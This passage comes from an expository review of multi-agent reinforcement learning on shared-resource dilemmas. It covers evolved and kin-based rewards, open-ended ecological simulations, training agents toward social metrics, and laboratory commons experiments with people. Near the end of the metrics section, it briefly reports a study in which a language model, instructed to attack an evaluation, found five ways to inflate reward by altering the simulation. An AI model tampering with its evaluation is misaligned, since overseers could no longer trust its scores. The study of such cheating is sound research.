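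This method is called population-based training. The copies also inherit the policy their parent has learned, which animals don't.

### Whom to select, and who plays with whom

Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements. With individual reward networks, each agent had its own network, which spread if the agent did well. With assortative matching, the system ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, agents counted as cooperative if they spent more steps cleaning. In Harvest, they counted as cooperative if they earned less than their group's average, which doesn't distinguish agents that held back from agents that were bad at harvesting.

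When reward networks were shared, they formed a population separate from the policies. All five players in an episode used the same reward network but had different policies. Policies spread according to their own return, and reward networks spread according to the whole group's return.

| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | total reward near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest |
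| None | assortative | same as without matching |
| Individual | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Individual | assortative | very high in both games |
| Shared, retrospective | random | about as high as with assortative matching or hand-set inequity aversion |

The baseline of 400 in Harvest is the score a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Matching did not help agents without a reward network, probably because selfish learners cooperate too little to be sorted by how much they cooperate. The shared network did not need matching, which is an advantage because agents in these games normally can't reliably tell who is cooperative.

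The prospective version was less stable and usually did worse. It relies on agents' predictions of future reward, which are poor early in training, while the retrospective version uses rewards that agents have already received.

In Harvest, groups with a shared retrospective network had very high equality, and those with prospective networks had less. Equality in Cleanup was lower and less steady even when total reward was high, as expected in a game where some agents have to leave the apples to clean. Agents in Harvest fined each other more if they had individual or prospective networks. Those with any reward network ate the apples much later on average than those without one, which ate them very early.

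Agents also evolved different motives in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended near zero, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from overharvesting. These weights would have been hard to guess in advance. However, the error bands on the learning curves show differences between agents in the population, not between separate runs, so it is unclear how reliably evolution finds these weights.

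### Why selection on groups made a difference

The ten herders from Hardin's pasture show why individual selection failed. Suppose only some herders have a motive to refrain from adding a cow. If groups form at random, both types have the same number of restrained partners on average, but those who add a cow earn 0.8 more. Selection on individual earnings therefore removes restraint. If each group contains only one type, restrained herders earn 0 each and the others −1, so selection spreads restraint.

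Restraint can be advantageous even if groups aren't completely uniform. Let *r* be the share of restrained herders among a restrained herder's partners, minus the same share among an unrestrained herder's partners. Restrained herders then have 9*r* more restrained partners than unrestrained herders do, and each of these partners spares them 0.2 of damage. Restraint is advantageous if 1.8*r* is greater than 0.8, so *r* must be above 0.44. Random groups have an *r* of 0. Sharing a reward network makes *r* equal to 1 for the agents' motives, although their policies still differ.

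Wang and colleagues add that because evolution spreads reward networks based on how well groups do over whole episodes, these networks give each agent an immediate signal about actions whose damage comes later.

They compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread from group to group regardless of how well any one person does. The analogy has limits, because someone has to add up the group's return and give all five players the same motives. The experiment therefore shows that group selection can find good motives, but not that they would spread among agents with separate owners.

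### Rewards for helping relatives

In nature, organisms often interact with relatives, who are likely to have inherited the same traits. The biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour costly help if *c* < *rb*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. The same rule applies to the herders, with *c* = 0.8 for the herder who shows restraint and *b* = 1.8 in total for the other nine.

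Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose building relatedness into the reward. Each agent has a list of genes, and its reward is

rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σⱼ h(i, j) × rⱼ

where *h* is the fraction of genes that two agents have in common. Unlike membership of a team, relatedness comes in degrees. One agent may have reason to cooperate with two others that have reason to fight each other.

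They tested this on prisoner's dilemmas between 64 Q-learners, each with a different combination of six genes. The agents could tell opponents apart but not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness exceeded *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. But this follows almost directly from the reward, because an agent that gains *h* times its partner's payoff does better by cooperating whenever *hb* exceeds *c*. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that Q-learning finds the better action. It does not show that natural selection would produce such a reward.

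In a second experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart and had to treat them all the same. They cooperated more when most of their connections were to relatives, as would happen if offspring stayed near their birthplace.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a world with limited food and water, births and deaths. They suggest rewarding an agent for each step that its genes survive, for each birth among its relatives, or for the number of its relatives alive. They expect agents to help even distant relatives when food is plentiful and to favour closer ones as food runs short, but they have not yet run the experiment.

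### Families on a grid

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek had already tried the last of these rewards in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Five families lived on a grid where each agent needed one unit of food per step. Agents could attack each other, and a killer took half its victim's food. Each agent earned a reward at every step for each living relative, and a final reward at death for the relatives expected to live on.

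Agents first learned to survive and to attack every other agent they met. Once they found enough food to reproduce, they met more relatives, and violence within families rose. They then learned to recognise and spare relatives, and lived longer. In the last phase, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their food. The population grew, but average lifespans fell.

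Abrantes and colleagues compared these learners with agents whose network weights evolved over repeated episodes. The evolutionary algorithm drew sets of weights at random, scored each set by the size of the family it produced, and shifted later draws towards the best ones. The evolved families were smaller but harvested in an orderly way, moving across the map in a diagonal line so that each agent stepped only on squares where food had fully regrown.

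This worked only when one family was alone on the map. When the two best evolved families shared a map with the two best families of learners, the learners quickly drove the evolved families to extinction. Managing a resource well therefore does not guarantee survival against competitors. The comparison does not show that learning is always better than evolution, because the algorithm was not designed for opponents that change over time.

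### Only one chance to learn

Agents trained in episodes can ruin a resource many times before they learn to preserve it. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024) gave agents a single life. The resource started at 500 units per agent and grew by 0.5% per step. An agent needed 2 units per step to live and could take up to 5. Initial growth was 2.5 units per agent per step, enough for an agent that took only what it needed. An agent that took 5 units every step would empty its share in about 140 steps.

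Each agent evolved its own set of 30 small neural networks. At each step it chose one at random, favouring those with better scores, and then scored that network by the logarithm of the agent's energy. It then bred a new network from two good ones and discarded the worst.

Agents without memory soon learned to take as much as they could, and most died, even when they were alone. A lone agent that could use its last 25 observations usually survived, because it ate less when the stock was falling. In groups of ten, memory delayed the collapse, but agents lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs. Payne and colleagues conclude that memory helped agents balance present and future needs but did not solve the social dilemma.

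The same study tested a form of deep Q-learning. Without memory, 16% of lone agents survived, but only because they failed to learn the greedy strategy. A high survival rate can therefore be a sign of poor learning.

### A commons that never resets

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) extends the 2017 commons game to a grid of 200 by 400 squares and runs it for a million steps without a reset. Food spreads to neighbouring squares, about a hundred times faster at one end of the map than at the other. Each empty square also has a 0.00005 chance per step of growing food on its own, so a bare patch can recover.

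The agents have energy instead of reward. They lose 0.025 units per step and gain 1 from each item of food, so they need to eat once every 40 steps. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps produces a copy of itself on the same square, with small random changes to its network. An agent dies if its energy stays too low for 200 steps, or when it reaches the maximum age of 650. Every agent that meets the threshold can reproduce, even if others perform better.

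An agent's energy cannot rise above 3 units, so an agent with a full store gains nothing by eating. In Harvest, by contrast, every apple adds to an agent's return, and the agents in Payne and colleagues' study also had a reason to keep hoarding. An agent in the world with the energy cap therefore gives up less by holding back, which makes it easier for restraint to evolve.

Hamon and colleagues started with 330 agents and plenty of food. The population grew and ate most of it. The numbers of agents and food items then rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. Early on, most agents moved long distances in straight lines and ate whatever they came across. After about 200,000 steps, others began to stay beside patches and wait for the food to spread. Both types coexisted for the rest of the run.

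To study individual behaviour, Hamon and colleagues put 50 evolved agents, one at a time, into small test worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them took a smaller share of their opportunities to eat when food was plentiful. The paper calls these nine sustainable foragers and the rest opportunistic travellers.

The count measures restraint only roughly. An agent that always ate sparingly would have counted as a traveller, because its behaviour would not have changed between worlds. With a 5% significance threshold for each agent, one or two of the nine could be due to chance. Because the foragers ate more readily when food was scarce, they protected rich patches but could deplete poor ones.

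When the agents in the test worlds could reproduce, average consumption rose significantly after newcomers appeared. The group later slowed again, and its members spread out and stayed near food without eating it. Hamon and colleagues attribute the rise to foragers becoming greedier under competition. But they averaged over all 50 agents, most of them travellers, so the average does not show which type changed.

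Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, even though the researchers had tuned the settings to find a stable world. In the run they describe in most detail, the survivors kept a few patches in the corners while most of the map stayed bare. In the other surviving run, patches were rare and most agents were travellers that lived on scattered food.

Much of this survival may be due to food that grows without other food nearby. On a bare map, the 80,000 squares would produce about four items per step, enough for 160 agents if they found them all. Overharvesting therefore has a milder penalty than in the 2017 game, where an empty patch stays empty until the next episode.

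Newborns appear next to their parents, so an agent that leaves nearby food uneaten may help feed its own offspring. Hamon and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. Placing newborns at random on the map would show whether restraint still evolves without nearby relatives.

### Local collapse and total collapse

Evolution cannot favor restraint when overharvesting kills every agent, including those that held back. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) shows this by comparing a local resource with a global one. With the local resource, agents that overharvested destroyed their own surroundings and died out. Agents that held back and defended their property survived and slowly spread as the resource seeped back into the empty areas. The population lasted for 1,000 steps in 98% of runs. With the global resource, overharvesting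 hurt all agents equally, and every population collapsed, after 123 steps on average.

Basic replicator equations leave out this local survival because they assume that the whole population mixes. The result also fits the 2017 commons game, where an agent could preserve apples only if it kept others out of its territory. In the evolutionary model, defending territory can also allow restrained harvesters to outlive greedy ones and take over their land.

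Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, found that larger worlds also protect a population. In worlds with a beach, extinction was rarer and came later on larger maps. Their biggest simulations had more than 60,000 agents and over a million squares. Agents needed water, energy and "biomass", a material they had to collect to reproduce.

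The main danger on the beach was getting lost, not overharvesting. Agents wandered inland from the water, could not find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on dry land. In one run where agents could not sense direction, this continued until too little biomass remained in the water, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run where they could, some learned to go inland and bring the biomass back, and the population lasted all 2 million steps.

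*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated predators and prey with births, deaths and evolving rewards. Newborns inherited how rewarding they found eating, moving and seeing other animals, but had to learn their behaviour from scratch. The prey were in effect a common-pool resource for the predators. In one run where predators caught prey easily, the predators evolved strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population crashed, and the predators died out.

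In other runs with these predators, the reward for eating could become negative, which Kanagawa and Doya suggest may have helped them hunt sustainably. But both rewards were positive in the only surviving run where predator numbers rose markedly, so greed, though risky, didn't always lead to collapse.

Social motives also evolved among the prey without any selection on group returns. In most of the standard runs, prey came to find the sight of other prey rewarding, probably because staying together gave each some protection. When food was scarcer, more prey preferred to be alone. The preference for company differs from altruism because the animal that has it also benefits.

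Extinctions make the settings harder to compare. In the setting with the most food, Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs because so many populations died out. The motives they report for that setting therefore come from the surviving populations, and may differ from the motives that evolved in those that died out.

### When higher returns bring more agents

In most of these worlds, a successful group grows until it needs more food. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a training method named after the economist Thomas Malthus. Agents of several "species" play on many islands. If a species earns high returns on one island, more of its members play there in later episodes. The total stays at 960, so when numbers rise on one island, they fall elsewhere.

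The method was designed to make agents explore, not to study overuse. In one game, crowding pushed agents away from an easy source of reward until they discovered a better one farther away. In another, agents could eat two kinds of shrub, and the reward rose each time they ate the same kind again but dropped to its lowest level when they switched. Agents that specialized in different kinds also helped each other, because each kind of shrub held back the other's growth. Four species learned to divide the work better than one species did, and earned higher returns both in total and per agent.

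Leibo and colleagues point out that when resources are scarce, population growth eventually uses up the gains from learning. A group's total harvest can therefore double without making any agent better off. Gordon described a similar process in fishing, where new boats arrive until the surplus is gone.

### Which metrics still work

The 2017 definition of efficiency needs only a small change when population size varies and no episode ends. Researchers can divide the food eaten during a fixed window by the window's length. Population size is often an adequate substitute for this rate. In Hamon and colleagues' world, for example, 400 agents with steady energy must be eating at least 10 items per step.

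Abrantes and colleagues used average population size as their main measure, reasoning that better policies support more agents with the same resources. Bejjani and colleagues measured the share of all biomass inside living agents. Neither measure shows how well the agents live. The population of the families on the grid was largest after lifespans had fallen, so average age at death, which Hamon and colleagues also tracked, can give the opposite ranking.

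Equality is harder to adapt. Suppose two agents eat at the same rate, but one has eaten 15 items in 600 steps and the other 1.5 items in 60. Their equality is only 0.59, entirely because they differ in age. Comparing rates of eating corrects for age, but deaths can still raise equality. Four agents with energies of 3, 3, 3 and 0 have an equality of 0.75, which rises to 1 among the living when the fourth starves. Researchers would therefore have to include agents that died during the window, or compare lifetime food and numbers of offspring among agents born at about the same time.

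The 2017 sustainability metric, which averages the times at which each agent receives rewards, does not work when agents are born and die during a run. If an agent lives for at most 650 steps in a million-step run, its average depends almost entirely on when it was born. Hamon and colleagues instead tracked the amount of food on the map and the number of agents.

Both are necessary. On the beach, total biomass stayed constant while the population died out, so measuring total biomass alone would not have revealed the extinction. Bejjani and colleagues also estimated the probability of extinction over time, using a method from medical statistics that allows for runs that end with the population still alive.

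The peace metric also loses its meaning, because dead agents do not return after a time-out. A fall in the number of active agents could be due to violence, hunger or old age. Bejjani and colleagues counted attacks per agent and deaths per attack. Agents that could see attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks were fatal. The share of all deaths caused by violence would be closer to what the peace metric was meant to measure.

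Survival is informative only if the rules allow both survival and extinction. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), food regrows more and more slowly until every agent dies, so the study counts births instead. Other simulations protect the population. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) raises the energy cost of living when there are more than 800 agents and gives extra help to species with three or fewer members. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) has a safeguard against a complete crash. A population may survive under such rules because of the safeguards, even if none of its members has evolved restraint.

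## Steering simulated societies towards a chosen metric

Perolat and colleagues introduced metrics for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace to summarise how a group had behaved. The metrics had no effect on what their agents learned. Researchers have since used such metrics as training goals, either for the agents themselves or for a planner, a separate learner that changes the group's rules or surroundings.

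Rewarding agents for a metric changes what a high score on it means. If training rewards agents only for collecting apples and they rarely tag each other, their high peace score is a by-product of how they harvest. If training rewards peace itself, agents will learn whatever behaviour raises the score most easily, which may be standing still. A measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

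### Learning a reward from ranked episodes

Equality and sustainability describe a whole episode, but agents learn most easily from a reward at every step. In August 2026, Caftory and colleagues proposed Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP) to turn one into the other. Five agents play Harvest, and training repeats three stages:

1. The agents play an episode. The program scores it on the chosen metric and stores it with up to 5,000 others.
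2. Each agent updates its own policy with PPO, using rewards that a neural network called the reward model predicts. The agents don't receive the game's own point per apple, so eating pays only if the model predicts that it does.
3. The program draws pairs of stored episodes and trains the reward model to predict which of the two scored higher.

All the agents share one reward model, which takes a single agent's observation and action and returns a number. Adding up these numbers over episodes *x* and *y* gives the sums *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, and the model's probability that *x* ranks higher is

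P = exp(sₓ) / (exp(sₓ) + exp(sᵧ))

With sums of 3 and 1, P is 0.88. If *x* scored higher, training pushes the two sums further apart, and if it scored lower, training pushes them in the opposite direction. Pairs with a large difference in score have more weight in training. Researchers commonly use this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to learn rewards from people's preferences, but MARP uses a metric in place of a person.

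The method has two variants. The joint-episode variant sums over the steps of all five agents, while the local-trajectory variant sums over one agent's steps and gives each agent the ranking of its episode. Suppose four agents strip a patch while the fifth leaves its apples alone, and the episode ranks low. The joint-episode model can still assign high values to the fifth agent's steps, as long as the group's total is low. The local-trajectory model has to rank the fifth agent below a greedy agent from a higher-ranked episode. Such errors may partly cancel out over many episodes, because greedy behaviour is more common in low-ranked ones.

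Neither variant can represent equality exactly, because the reward model scores one step at a time from a small window of the map, which doesn't show how much any agent has eaten so far. Two agents might eat 20 apples each in one episode, and 40 and 0 in another. The reward model can score the equal episode higher only by using visible signs that tend to go with equality.

### What happened to each metric

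With MARP aimed at efficiency, both variants escaped the collapse that trapped PPO agents rewarded for their own apples. The joint-episode model predicted less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by four others, a distinction it learned from rankings alone. The local-trajectory model did not distinguish significantly between the two cases, so caution about isolated apples cannot fully explain the recovery.

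Caftory and colleagues chart the scores over five runs and describe the direction of each change. To combine two goals, they multiplied the metrics.

| Target | Effect on the metrics |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | harvest recovered; equality steadily declined in the local-trajectory variant |
| Efficiency × equality | equality ended high in both variants, after a deeper collapse early in training |
| Efficiency × sustainability | higher sustainability than with efficiency alone, with no loss of efficiency |
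| Efficiency × peace | higher peace than with efficiency alone, with no loss of efficiency |

Neither variant was consistently better. The decline in equality is the clearest case of an untargeted metric getting worse, and adding equality to the target corrected it.

These results show that rankings of whole episodes can steer agents that see only part of the map. The comparison was with selfish agents, so the results do not show that predicting rewards works better than simpler ways of pursuing a group goal. In SocialJax, PPO agents did far better than selfish ones just by learning from the group's total reward, and a similar control would be informative here. MARP's store of old episodes may also have helped, as stored experience may have helped the deep Q-network, but Caftory and colleagues did not test this.

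MARP was presented as a proof of concept and tested in one game, with five agents of the same kind. A program scored every episode exactly, whereas human judges would be less consistent. A single ranking per episode also makes it hard to credit a brief or rare action that had a large effect.

### Penalising unequal rewards

Researchers can also train agents with a penalty based on a metric, in addition to the ordinary reward. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, using a harvesting game where some agents moved more slowly than others. The penalty grew with the gap between the two groups' past rewards, and with the gap between the future rewards that the agents' value networks predicted. The penalty made outcomes fairer on every fairness measure in the study, but both groups earned less than under ordinary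 PPO, by similar proportions.

The slower agents were therefore worse off in absolute terms, although the penalty was meant to protect them. A similar percentage loss for everyone can also shrink the gap between agents without making their shares more equal. If returns of 100 and 60 both fall by a fifth, to 80 and 48, the difference shrinks from 40 to 32 but the Gini coefficient stays the same. Part of a measured gain in fairness could come from this effect.

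### Moving players and walls

Another way to steer a group is to change the agents' environment rather than the agents themselves. In *Should I tear down this wall?*, Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020) built a central agent that could make one change per episode. In Cleanup, it could move a player, the waste or the apples at step 325 of 1,000. In Harvest, it could add or remove a stretch of wall at step 30, choosing from 15 random options or doing nothing.

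Kramár and colleagues trained a neural network on about 200,000 ordinary episodes to predict how much more each player would earn from a given state. To judge a change, the central agent edited a snapshot of the game, ran the network on the edited version and calculated the total return or Gini coefficient from the new predictions. It then chose the change with the best result, without ever having practised making these changes.

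As a benchmark, the researchers simulated every option four times and picked the one with the best average. The table shows the average effect of a random choice, the benchmark choice and the choice made by the best of three types of network. Without any change, Harvest had an average total return of 585 and a Gini coefficient of 0.31. In Cleanup, the figures were 1,570 and 0.20.

| Change | Goal | Random choice | Simulation benchmark | Prediction network |
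|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a wall (Harvest) | raise total return | +12.9 | +37.8 | +44.4 |
| Add a wall (Harvest) | raise total return | −1.5 | +71.2 | +13.4 |
| Remove a wall (Harvest) | lower Gini | −0.001 | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| Add a wall (Harvest) | lower Gini | +0.015 | −0.022 | +0.003 |
| Add a wall (Harvest) | raise Gini | +0.015 | +0.099 | +0.043 |
| Move a player (Cleanup) | lower Gini | +0.003 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
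| Move a player (Cleanup) | raise Gini | +0.003 | +0.048 | +0.046 |

The central agent achieved 56% of the benchmark's improvement over random choice, averaged over the three networks and 11 tasks. The network in the table achieved about 67%. It sometimes beat the benchmark, because four simulations of a noisy game give only rough estimates. But when it added walls to reduce inequality, the result was slightly worse than leaving the map unchanged. Free-standing walls never appeared in its training data, so it had to extrapolate their effects.

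Raising inequality was much easier than reducing it. The benchmark could raise the Gini coefficient in Harvest by 0.099 with a well-placed wall but lower it by only 0.022. If a planner had this power, the harm from a badly chosen target could therefore exceed the benefit from a well-chosen one.

The study's main limitation is that the players' policies stayed fixed, so the results measure a wall's effect only on players that could not adapt to it. The 2017 experiments retrained agents on each map, and single-entrance rooms let early learners build lasting monopolies. A wall that helps players with fixed policies might also lead to monopolies once players learn to guard it.

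### Planners and agents that adapt to each other

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, simulated an economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses while a planner sets income tax rates. The agents and the planner both learn, so each has to adapt to the other. One version of the planner was trained to maximise equality times productivity. With four agents, it scored 12% higher than a leading formula from tax theory, and with ten agents it scored 8.6% higher. The agents also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, caution that findings from such simulations are only as valid as the underlying model is plausible.

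*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses a planner to apply the idea to shared resources. In its model, 50 individuals form a network with an average of four neighbours each, and every individual has a resource pool that it shares with its neighbours. Those who cooperate contribute to all the pools they belong to, and the pools grow by 50%, up to a limit. The individuals tend to copy neighbours whose latest payoff was higher than their own, rather than learning by reinforcement.

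The planner decides only how to divide each pool, and the study compares it with two fixed rules, equal shares and shares proportional to contributions. Suppose one member of a five-person pool contributes 2.5 units and the others contribute nothing. The pool grows to 3.75. With equal shares, the contributor gets back 0.75, a net loss of 1.75, while each of the others gains 0.75. With proportional shares, the contributor receives the full 3.75.

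Equal allocation drove cooperation and resources to almost zero. Proportional allocation rewarded cooperation but created a poverty trap, because an individual needs a minimum holding to contribute. Defectors received nothing, fell below the minimum and could never cooperate again. About half the population kept cooperating, and the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65.

The planner learned from average resources alone. In 200-step tests on networks with a few very well-connected members, cooperation still rose to almost 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Even when everyone cooperates and every pool is split equally, the coefficient is 0.28, because well-connected members draw from more pools. The study notes that targeting average resources did not guarantee such low inequality. The average could have been high even if a few members held most of the resources.

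When trained from scratch, the planner failed to find this policy in all eight attempts, and cooperation averaged 5%. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts when it began by imitating three hand-written rules: equal shares, proportional shares and a mixture that depends on the state of the pool.

In longer tests on new networks, cooperation under the learned policy also declined later on two of the four network types, and inequality rose. A simpler rule distilled from the planner was more reliable over 20,000 steps. It mostly pays members in proportion to their contributions, but shares more equally when a neighbourhood is poor or when a well-connected member's neighbourhood is rich. In some conditions, it also lets poorly connected members keep more of their own pools.

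### High scores with little behind them

Peace, equality and sustainability would each be a risky target without efficiency. Agents can achieve perfect peace by standing still and perfect equality by eating one apple each, so training for either alone would give them no reason to seek a large harvest, even though both are compatible with one. Sustainability is a worse target because agents would score highest by waiting until the last step to eat.

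Multiplying by efficiency removes these solutions, since a group that harvests nothing scores zero. It also removes most of the incentive to wait. If agents harvest at a constant rate from step *s* to the final step *T*, their total is proportional to *T* − *s* and their average reward time is (*T* + *s*)/2. The product is proportional to *T*² − *s*², which is highest when they start immediately.

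Multiplying metrics together still allows trade-offs that a designer might not want. Efficiency times peace favours a group that spends a quarter of its time in time-outs over a fully peaceful one if the violence raises the harvest by more than a third. Efficiency times equality ranks groups as Sen welfare does, so it can favour a group in which one member gets nothing. Efficiency alone can favour a monopoly, like the one in Mohamed and colleagues' study.

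Under equal allocation in the network study, everyone was equally poor on three types of network, so the Gini coefficient fell to almost zero. On the fourth type, a few individuals held the little that was left, so the coefficient came close to 1. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, agents that left hardly any apples in Harvest also had high equality.

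*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which mainly tests control programs written by language models, has another example. In its version of Cleanup, a simple hand-written program that sends each agent to the nearest apple had the highest average equality, 0.61, but an efficiency of only 0.10. The best programs written by a language model had an equality of 0.54 and an efficiency of 2.75. Sustainability, unlike equality, was much lower for the simple program, at 16 compared with 433.

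None of these studies reports agents that waited and then stripped the resource. The closest case is in the apple-gathering game of *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where a basic Q-learner had the highest sustainability (508) and the lowest efficiency (0.77). The best programs had a sustainability of 503 and an efficiency of 4.59. Apples in that game return every 25 steps, so even a poor harvester can collect them at a steady pace.

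In the 2017 commons game, peace was high but the harvest was poor during the collapse, so training for peace alone would have favoured the collapse over the recovery.

None of these groups was trained on the metric that made it look good. They show that misleadingly high scores are possible, but not how often training would produce them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also tested deliberate cheating by instructing the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the evaluation. The model found five ways to do so by altering the simulation itself. Some raised the measured reward by up to 59 times and also improved the social metrics. The paper found no evidence of such cheating in its ordinary runs.

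## Experiments with people

Perolat and colleagues modelled the commons game on laboratory experiments. Those experiments show which features of the simulated societies also appear among people, and what people do that the agents could not.

### A commons on a screen

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and a colleague (2010) put 165 people into 33 groups of five. Each group shared a field of 29 by 29 cells that started with 210 tokens, worth 2 cents each. Participants moved with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to pick up a token. They played six periods of four minutes.

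Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, gives the regrowth rule. Every second, an empty cell produces a token with probability

0.01 × n / 8

where *n* is the number of its eight neighbouring cells that hold tokens. An empty cell surrounded by tokens refills after 100 seconds on average. One with a single token beside it takes 800 seconds, more than three times the length of a period. As in the 2017 game, nothing regrows on an empty field.

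This rule makes growth fastest when the field is half full. If a fraction *d* of the 841 cells hold tokens, spread evenly, the field gains about 8.41 × *d*(1 − *d*) tokens per second, which is 1.6 at the opening density of a quarter and 2.1 at a half. A group therefore does best by letting the field grow to half full, holding it there and clearing it just before time runs out. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues estimated that a group could collect 665 tokens this way. A group that collects everything at once gets only a few more than the original 210.

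In some periods, participants could give up one token to take two away from someone else, exchange text messages before the harvest began, or do both. Each group had one or both of these options for three periods and neither for the other three. About half the groups started with neither.

### What talking and fining did

Groups that began without either option emptied the field in about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third periods. Hardin's prediction held for these groups. The table shows regression estimates of how the group's harvest changed under other conditions, from a baseline of 298 tokens per period. The table leaves out tokens lost to fines.

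| Condition | Change in tokens per period |
|---|---|
| Talking allowed now | +92 |
| Fining allowed now | +4, indistinguishable from zero |
| Extra effect of having both now | +13, indistinguishable from zero |
| Talking allowed in the first three periods | +121 |
| Fining allowed in the first three periods | −32 |
| Each successive period with talking only | +17 |
| Each successive period with neither | −10 |

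Talking helped even though nobody could enforce an agreement, and groups that could talk at the start kept most of the benefit after they no longer could. Many groups agreed to leave the field alone for a set time so that it could fill up.

Fining alone did not increase the harvest. Participants fined each other in only half the periods that allowed it, about three times per period when they could not talk and twice when they could. Fined participants slowed down if the group could talk, but otherwise harvested like everybody else. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues explain that a fine without words is ambiguous, since it might be for how much the person took, where, or how fast. When groups could talk, the main reason people gave for fining somebody was a broken agreement. When they could not, many held back because they feared retaliation, although fined participants retaliated only 13% of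 the time.

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues were puzzled that groups that could both talk and fine harvested less once they lost both options, whereas groups that could only talk did not harvest less after losing that option. The drop occurred where participants had used fines, so the researchers suggest that fining weakens agreements. But groups with more rule-breakers would also have had more reason to fine, so the fines may have been a result of rule-breaking rather than the cause of the drop. This treatment also had only six groups.

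Agreements also depend on people being able to check them. Janssen ran 23 more groups, in some of which participants saw only the area within six cells of their own avatar. Before any talking, the groups with this limited view collected more than groups with a full view, probably because they took longer to notice that others were harvesting fast. Once groups could talk, each further period of talk added about 52 tokens for those with a full view but only 20 for those with a limited one. Participants also picked more isolated tokens, which were the most important to leave, when nobody else was close enough to see them.

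Groups will pay for the chance to talk. When Janssen, Lee and Tyson made communication costly, it still improved group performance in every treatment.

### Territories in the laboratory and at sea

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) let groups talk face to face over three rounds. The title refers to territorial use rights in fisheries, which put fishers or communities in charge of particular areas. Groups kept emptying the field when they couldn't talk, but when they could, they harvested more slowly and divided up the space, although the rules still allowed everyone to harvest anywhere. Participants who had played an earlier version with private plots recreated the plots. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well, but invented a wider variety of rules.

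Participants in Janssen's 2013 study typically split the field into four corners and a middle. They also agreed to spare single tokens, and most groups planned to grab everything in the last 30 seconds.

Lobster fishers in Maine hold permanent spots within a bay under rules they developed themselves. These rules, like the lots drawn at Alanya, are easy to police because a boat in the wrong place is evidence of a violation, even if no one has seen it fishing.

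*Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008) tested plots directly, without letting participants talk. Each of the 33 groups shared a field of 1,000 cells, half of which held tokens at the start. In the first round, groups emptied the field after 82 seconds on average, and each participant collected about 180 tokens, a third of what they could have earned in a careful group. Groups with more unequal shares collected more in total, because their slower members left tokens that had time to multiply. The faster members took most of the gain.

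In the second round, some groups received private plots and others could vote for them. A vote in favour cost 50 tokens, and the plots were introduced if at least three of the five members paid. Nine of 20 groups adopted them. Their members collected 278 tokens each, compared with 178 in groups that voted the plots down, and the field lasted 290 seconds instead of 86. Groups that were given plots did about as well as groups that voted for them.

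The plots had no fences, so participants could take tokens from their neighbours. Each theft carried a 10% chance of getting caught, with a penalty of 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that. A theft therefore earned half a token on average for a participant who had never been caught, and lost half a token for one who had been caught twice. Participants stole an average of about 16 tokens, nearly all within a few cells of the border, and they stole more when the neighbouring plot was fuller than their own. Thirty per cent never stole. Real territories are also vulnerable to theft, and in Chile disputes between fishing communities and poachers have turned violent.

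When the plots disappeared in the third round, groups that had used them still harvested 40–55% more than in the first round, but less equally. Participants who had voted for plots continued to harvest slowly, and those who had voted against them took advantage of their restraint.

### People and learning agents compared

People in the laboratory and agents in the simulations both depleted the resource early, but on very different timescales. The 12 agents in the 2017 simulation needed about 900 episodes to become skilled enough to do this, while people, who already knew how to steer towards a token and what it was worth, did it in the first four minutes. The agents began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, but people in these experiments played six periods at most, so the laboratory results cannot show whether people would also recover through trial and error alone.

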